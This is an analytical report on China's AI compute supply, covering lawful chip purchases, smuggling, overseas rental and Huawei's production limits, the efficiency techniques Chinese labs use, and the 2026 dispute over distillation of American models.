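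These figures probably overstate China's share of all AI use. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A download may be only a test, and one company can download the same model thousands of times. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Mozilla itself found businesses still favour closed models because open ones are harder to deploy and support. One investor, however, predicted to Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

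China's chip shortage limits this kind of success less than it limits training, because foreign users of an open-weight model can supply their own chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia H200s and Blackwell GPUs in the cloud. A company in Brazil that did the same would be using a Chinese model on American hardware, which could count as either a success or a failure under David Sacks's target of 80% of the world using American technology.

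## How much computing power does China have, and where does it come from?

In early 2026, Chinese companies could use about as much computing power as 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. About a sixth of it came from chips that foreign companies had legally sold to China. The rest came from chips made in China, smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad.

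To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100s, and a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
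| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backwards from the chips needed to train and run Chinese models. He reached 2.8 million too, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because his total depends on an assumed utilization rate. Corvino calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that the whole fleet runs at 20% of its capacity, which gives 2.8 million (558,000 ÷ 0.2). Assuming 40% instead would give 1.4 million.

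China had 1.59 million petaflops of computing power at the end of 2025, according to an official figure in a speech on the National Data Administration's website. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If the figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000.

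### Six to one or nine to one?

Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency in November 2026, puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at seven to one but does not explain how he calculated it. Parrack (2026) uses nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research group Forethought. In December the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the ratio at eight to one nationally and ten to one between the two countries' top five labs.

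The national figures could differ solely because of how they count rented chips. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. That is almost nine times the 1.8 million inside China, but less than six times China's total if it includes the million or so that Chinese companies rent abroad.

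Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that in 2027 the chips installed in the United States will provide six times as much computing power as Chinese firms have available from all sources. The ratio would be twelve to one if Washington strictly enforced its limits on smuggling and rental and withdrew the H200 licences. Both ratios are lower than they would otherwise be because the comparison leaves out American companies' data centres abroad and counts rented chips as Chinese.

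Any count that stops in 2025 also makes the gap look too small. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025, and most of them are going to American companies. King projects that China's own chips in 2026, not counting rented ones, will amount to less than 5% of America's. As Chan told Congress, part of the gap comes from Chinese labs' shortage of capital, not from export controls.

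For research, the comparison between individual labs matters more than the national total. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. This is hard to reconcile with IFP's ten-to-one ratio for the top five, unless that Chinese lab holds most of its group's compute or the two estimates count different things. Parrack also thinks that 3.5 times the compute would make research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root, because researchers can't run every experiment at once. The lab in the earlier example, which runs seven times as many tests, would therefore progress less than seven times as fast.

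### What China bought lawfully

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimates of lawful sales, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their revenue. Before the first controls, Chinese companies bought roughly 198,000 A100s. They then bought 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted that chip, and these still make up a quarter of all lawfully purchased compute.

The H20 makes up nearly half of the total. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them before April 2025. These equal 224,000 H200s by calculation speed, but 1.25 million by memory bandwidth. An estimate in H100-equivalents is therefore a fair guide to how much China can train, but understates how many users it can serve.

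The H200 has added little to China's computing power so far. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the eleven months after President Trump agreed to allow sales.

### What smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's figure, mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers handled more of the newest chips.

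Epoch estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists alleged had gone missing or been smuggled. These came to 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. It then lowered the total to account for possibly false allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000.

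Both results depend heavily on guesses. Epoch thinks investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, and total smuggling would be eight times as large at 10% as at 80%. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the compute on its list.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, gives a much larger estimate. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* (Tom's Hardware) converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs.

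The Supermicro case suggests somewhat fewer. Grunewald says the $2.5 billion of servers in that case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that they contained 80,000 chips with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100-equivalents. This is above the top of Epoch's range, but it covers most of an additional year of smuggling.

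SemiAnalysis's published evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records the country of origin. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, China lists it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

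The servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than the ordinary, legal servers that could otherwise explain much of that trade. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At the Supermicro price, this would buy about 440 megawatts of chips, so most of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from earlier years or from data that SemiAnalysis hasn't published. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a similar mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

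Prosecutors have proved much less than this. In the Supermicro indictment, they allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, but they trace only $510 million of them there. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received the servers. Grunewald points out that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centres, so OBON could hardly have used them all itself. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. A plea deal in a smaller American case, involving Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

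Some banned chips have turned up in China. In late November, Haslam (2026) reported on racks in a Chinese data centre in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. Chinese financing documents also describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

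Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The renting was generally legal. US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it hasn't said how many it found there. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited say they never had Megaspeed's servers.

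The missing 50,000 chips make up more than a third of the compute on Epoch's list. If Nvidia's later count is right, the total on the list falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. The Commerce Department has evidently not accepted Megaspeed's denial. On 23 November 2026 it put the company and six others in South-East Asia on the Entity List, whose members need special permission to receive American technology.

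By then the case had led Jensen Huang to resign, though Nvidia's board reinstated him after eleven days. He stepped down that month over reports about his private life, including a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation). American officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) notes that the Trump administration had not reached that conclusion and that Beijing calls the claim a smear.

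In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. In early December 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He maintained that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. In his prepared remarks, quoted in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026), he said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy.

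Huang's testimony clearly retreats from Nvidia's position in 2025. It confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much. If Nvidia has found Megaspeed's chips, as it claims, the documented amount would be considerably smaller.

### What Chinese companies rent

Rental may be the largest source of Chinese compute, and it is the hardest to measure, because cloud companies don't publish their customers' nationalities. King adds up the reported deals and gets about 670,000 H100-equivalents. For an upper limit, she subtracts the chips set aside for American labs from all those that cloud companies own, which leaves about 9 million available to rent. Chinese companies must be renting far fewer than that, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end.

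Chinese companies rent up to a quarter of their computing power, mostly in Malaysia, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates the rented share at 36%. The largest uncertainty in its estimate is a single cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle.

American licences for the H200 reportedly allow each Chinese customer to buy up to 75,000 chips, but renting chips had no such limit until November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency began mapping these rentals in the summer, after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

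ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre. One of its readers objected, and seems to be right, because chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building during training, so the distance to China hardly matters. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

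The November rule on remote access has already disrupted this market. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. China would lose more than a third of its computing power if all the rented compute disappeared, but Chinese companies can still use data centres in the United States.

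### Why Chinese factories can't fill the gap

Huawei's Ascend chips account for most of the compute from Chinese companies, but much of it relies on foreign parts. The Ascend 910C supplies more than half of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Huawei is now using up its stock of foreign parts and depends increasingly on Chinese factories.

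Huawei's main chip manufacturer is SMIC, which can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines. It uses older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. To draw lines finer than these machines can print in one pass, SMIC prints a single layer in several passes and fits new lines between the earlier ones. Each extra pass raises the cost and the risk of misalignment. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

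The next difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the yield is roughly:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. If D is 0.2, a processor of 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two in a 910C, would have a yield of 26%. The yield would be 45% for a processor of 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei chose for the newer Ascend 950. The smaller design gets about 70% more working silicon from the same wafer, but each chip has less room for computing.

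SMIC has enough capacity to make far more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If it used them all for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions of processors a year.

High-bandwidth memory now limits production. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically, so one bad layer can ruin a stack. With eight layers, a success rate of 96% per layer gives a yield of 72%, but 85% per layer gives only 27%. Actual yields are similar. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports a yield of 20% to 30% for the newest high-bandwidth memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

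Before the United States banned sales of this memory in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, nearly twice as many as in 2025:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory |
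| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and even that figure may be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei has a design with twice as many data connections in the same space as its Korean rivals' current chips, but the design doesn't solve CXMT's yield problem.

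Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also estimated 4% for 2026, even though it assumed Huawei would make two million chips.

Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion. At 8-bit operations, the Ascend is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The gap with the B300 is smaller in memory bandwidth. The 950DT version of the Ascend reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, half as fast as the B300, and Epoch AI assumes that it costs half as much, about $20,000. A customer who mainly needs bandwidth for inference would therefore get as much per dollar from either chip. The 950PR version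 reads only 1,600 gigabytes a second, so Huawei sells it for processing prompts, the part of inference that needs more calculation and less bandwidth.

The clearest comparison of power use is between complete systems of the previous generation. Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwells. Nvidia claims its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell.

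Huawei's software widens the practical gap. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

More memory would solve only part of Huawei's problem. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the overall gap in computing power is nearly 200 to one. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 to one by 2028 but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine to one, which would leave an overall gap of about 100 to one.

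### Why Beijing discouraged H200 purchases

The shortage is so severe that one would expect China to buy every H200 it could. IFP estimated that Chinese labs could use chips of that generation to build training computers as capable as American ones at a 50% higher cost. If twelve customers had each bought the reported maximum of 75,000, they would have obtained 900,000 chips, with slightly more combined computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

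American conditions, including the 25% duty, made the purchases less attractive. Beijing also restricted them because it wants Chinese labs to buy domestic chips, as Wang writes in Freedom Frequency. It had already restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales of that chip again in July 2025.

These limits can't do much for Huawei's production in 2026, because a shortage of memory, not customers, is holding it back. They could help later if labs have to use Ascend chips, since the labs will find software faults that Huawei can then fix, and memory makers can expand knowing they will have buyers. Beijing also has reason to doubt that American supplies would last, after Washington blocked the H20 and then allowed it again within four months.

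Beijing is therefore giving up computing power now for a supply that Washington can't cut off. This is reasonable if the competition will last decades, but damaging if the next few years are decisive, as Anthropic argues. IFP expected H200 sales to do little to slow China's push for its own chips, and Beijing's restrictions support that prediction.

Beijing's commitment has limits. Selling smuggled Nvidia chips isn't illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Limiting lawful purchases gives those labs more reason to smuggle or rent chips, which makes them more dependent on the two sources Washington is now trying to cut off.

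## What have Chinese engineers achieved with fewer chips?

Chinese labs have reduced how much calculation a model needs for each word, how much memory it uses while running and how long its chips wait for data. Much of how they did this is public because the labs publish long technical reports with their models. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 and trained on 2,048 H800s, the Nvidia chips with slowed links.

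### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to the eight that best match it, plus one more expert that handles every token.

Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and using all of them would have taken 18 times as many operations. A model that used all of them would probably also have been better, so the real saving is less than 18-fold.

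A mixture-of-experts model wastes chips if it keeps using the same few experts. Other labs had discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to the score used to select each expert, lowering the number when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused.

DeepSeek also shrank the memory needed for attention, the step in which a model looks back at earlier tokens. For each token, a model normally stores a "key", which it uses to judge how relevant the token is, and a "value", which holds the token's content. This store, the KV cache, grows with every word of a conversation. DeepSeek's model stores one short list of numbers, c, and works out the keys and values from it:

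c = W₁h, key = W₂c, value = W₃c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and the model learns the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ in training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a memory saving of up to 93.3%.

Low-precision arithmetic saved time as well. Labs usually trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can in theory handle twice as fast. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so when numbers share a scale, one unusually large value can cause the others to be rounded to almost nothing. DeepSeek reduced this error by giving small groups of numbers their own scale. It also found that the H800 lost precision in long sums, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training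 error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

The last problem was communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips constantly had to send tokens to one another, which took about as long as the calculation itself. Chips in the same server exchanged data at 160 GB/s, but the links between servers ran at only 50 GB/s. DeepSeek let each token go to at most four servers, sent it across the slow network first and then passed it on over the faster links inside each server. It also divided the work so that the chips could calculate one part while the data for another part was in transit, which removed nearly all of the delay.

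### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours of training, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The main training run took 2.664 million hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Post-training is the final stage, in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason.

DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million chip-hours is believable. To perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, each H800 would have to average 343 trillion operations a second, only 17% of its top 8-bit speed, so DeepSeek would not have needed a secret cluster.

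But the figure covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The calculation also omits salaries, data, and the cost of serving the model to users. Nor does it include the cost of R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model whose answers the company used in the final stage of training V3.

The $5.6 million figure also doesn't show how much money DeepSeek needed up front. Anthropic quoted a price of about $40 million for 1,700 H100s, and at that rate a cluster of 2,048 would cost about $48 million. Adding this to the rent would count the chips twice, but a lab that can't rent needs the money to buy chips before it can start training. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run if you already had DeepSeek's recipe, but comparing it with an American lab's whole research budget makes no sense.

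### What the labs added in 2026

Chinese labs have used their savings mostly to train larger models on more data:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
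| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not disclosed | unknown |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Many of the new methods reduce the computation needed to process long texts, such as those produced by AI agents that work for hours. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. In 2025, DeepSeek addressed this with sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens using little computation, and the model then applies full attention only to those with the highest scores.

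Z.ai adopted this method for GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that it cuts attention computation for long texts by a third to a half. Z.ai reduced computation further in GLM-5.2 by having every four sparse-attention layers share one indexer (*Multi-layer Indexer*, 2026).

DeepSeek V4 compresses the stored memory before searching it. Some layers merge the entries for several tokens into one and use an indexer to choose among the merged entries. Other layers compress the memory much more and read all the resulting entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory that its predecessor, V3.2, used.

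By September DeepSeek had gone further. V4.1 Flash lets layers share their stored memory, keeps most of it as 4-bit numbers, and skips most of the work in the upper half of the network while reading a prompt. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it stores 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens take up less than one gigabyte, compared with 389 gigabytes at the first model's rate, which is more than four H20s could hold.

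DeepSeek also reports that before post-training, V4.1 Flash is about as good as V4 Pro at knowledge, reasoning and programming. V4.1 Flash took less than half as much computing to train, according to the estimates in the table. Both results come from DeepSeek's own tests, and the company attributes them to better training data as well as better design.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Each layer also draws selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that these and other changes together produced about 2.5 times as much improvement per unit of computing as in K2, the company's model from a year earlier. According to the same paper, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up the low-level programs that run on the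 chips.

Outsiders can't check the 2.5 figure the way they can check DeepSeek's hours. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service, points out that Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many chips it used, which kind, or for how long. An efficient model can also still be expensive to run. K3 uses about twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, compared with the $3.48 that CAISI lists for DeepSeek.

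### How much hardware can efficiency replace?

Researchers often combine chips and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = hardware × efficiency

What an AI lab can achieve depends on how many operations its hardware can perform and how much capability it gets from each one. A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips can match that rival by getting ten times as much capability from each operation.

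AI efficiency improves roughly threefold a year across the field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running models falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware, with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75. It also cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found a median improvement of about tenfold a year, but the cases ranged from 2 to 400 and the paper describes its method as unreliable.

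If efficiency triples every year, making up a tenfold shortage of chips takes:

t = ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years

It would take more than five years at the low end of the range and 14 months at the high end. Yet the best Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind.

Much of the difference comes from the calculation itself. Two years is how long a lab with a fixed number of chips would need to match what its rival can do today. The measured lag runs backwards in time, to when American labs had the effective compute that Chinese labs have now, and American labs had far fewer chips then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in computing for the largest training runs at about five times a year. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so a tenfold deficit is equivalent to ten months:

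| American advantage in chips | Time to make up through efficiency alone | Expected lag behind past American models |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (Parrack, single labs) | 14 months | 6 months |
| 7 times (Wang, national) | 21 months | 9 months |
| 10 times (IFP, top five labs) | 25 months | 10 months |

If Parrack's ratio is right, the lag expected from the chip shortage alone almost exactly matches the measured lag. If the ratio is ten to one, Chinese labs are two to six months closer to US labs than their chip supply would lead us to expect. The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good methods and spend the same share of their chips on training, and either assumption could be wrong.

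Chinese labs can save research work by copying each other. Z.ai adapted its model to sparse attention with 20 billion tokens of training, about 2% of what DeepSeek had used for the same step. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 both use versions of DeepSeek's compressed attention memory. When several labs publish, each can use the others' results, while American labs that keep their methods secret have to repeat one another's work.

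A national chip shortage need not prevent a good training run. Training DeepSeek-V3 occupied 2,048 chips for 57 days, and Chinese companies had bought 116,000 H800s. But the shortage still affects other work, such as serving users. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's release, demand nearly reached the limit of Moonshot's cluster and the company stopped taking new subscribers, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) also reports the suspension.

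Chinese models may score close to American ones partly because some tests are now too easy to distinguish the top models. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash matches closed American models on most benchmarks, but concedes that it trails on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4*, puts the company's model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

### Did the chip shortage cause the efficiency?

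Many analysts think having fewer chips pushed Chinese labs to use compute more efficiently. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum says the labs found forms of attention that need less compute because they had less of it, "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique", as he says American labs did at first (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

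The best evidence that Chinese engineers adapted to restricted chips is DeepSeek's work on data exchange. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links inside a server to comply with the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek designed its routing around the exact speeds it had. DeepSeek also chose other settings to suit the H800. Z.ai's engineers found that the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) in DeepSeek-V3 suited that chip but not other hardware, so they used a third fewer.

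Most of the other methods came from earlier work. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the use of experts in modern language models to GShard, a Google system of 2020 with more than 600 billion parameters. In its own reports, DeepSeek credits earlier work on 8-bit training, on predicting several tokens at once, and on letting the upper half of a network reuse the memory of the lower half. Teams outside China had also thought of giving small groups of numbers their own scale, and Nvidia had announced support for it in its Blackwell chips before V3 came out. American labs therefore had several of these methods, or could have had them, before DeepSeek used them. It is hard to know which ones they use in their closed models, because they publish so little.

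*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, relative to American research, Chinese research shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently. Around major American policy events, weekly new copies of open-source language-model code also rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers, compared with 0.012 among American ones.

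Jin and colleagues describe this as an association. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and OpenAI didn't offer it in China. Chinese developers therefore gained a second reason to build and adapt open models at about the same time as the first. Comparing them with developers in other countries that lacked ChatGPT but could buy chips freely would help separate the two causes.

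There is little sign that scarcity made Chinese engineers improve efficiency faster than everyone else. Efficiency was already improving 2.7-fold a year before 2023, largely in labs that could buy any chip they could afford, and Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in a year is no faster. Scarcity seems to have directed Chinese engineers towards particular problems, such as slow links and long texts.

### Who gains most from an efficient method?

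A method that both sides adopt doesn't change the ratio between them unless it works better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 training runs, with 2.6-fold coming from improvements that helped small and large runs equally. Most of the rest came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with the size of the run, so a lab with more chips gains more from a change like that.

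Very sparse models such as K3 may also benefit the side with better hardware, because they need fast links between many chips. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems of at least 64 chips. Nvidia sells systems of 72 linked GPUs, but 腾讯科技 doubts that Moonshot has many of them. Huawei's larger systems could be used instead, though they use far more electricity.

Methods that save memory are especially useful to Chinese labs because high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production. If a model needs a quarter of the memory for each conversation, the same chip can serve more users, and a chip with slower memory becomes more useful. An American lab saves the same proportion but has less trouble buying more memory. These methods probably help China more in serving users than in training new models. Z.ai has also adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips.

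### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is normal inside AI labs. To build V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming. It then had a single model write answers and adjusted it so that its probabilities for each token moved closer to the specialists'. A rival using an American lab's model usually sees only the finished text, not the probabilities, so it has to collect a large number of answers and train on those.

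The dispute is over whether Chinese labs do this with American models against the owners' terms. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

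In an April memo, the White House took up the accusation and blamed mostly Chinese groups for "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). The State Department then named the same three companies in a cable that TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* describes as a global warning.

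In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build Kimi K3. Officials said Moonshot had distilled models including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several experts objected that the officials had shown no evidence and that copyright doesn't protect a model's outputs.

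Xian's reply does not fully rule out distillation. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, which its cluster could complete in under three hours. Moonshot could in principle have added material from Fable 5 at the end of training, and it could have used older Claude models for much longer. But it would have had to collect the models' answers first, and there is no public evidence that it did. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters that K3's gains came mainly from its original design. 李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

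In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024 from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. China's foreign ministry called the charges "groundless", Osmonbekov reports.

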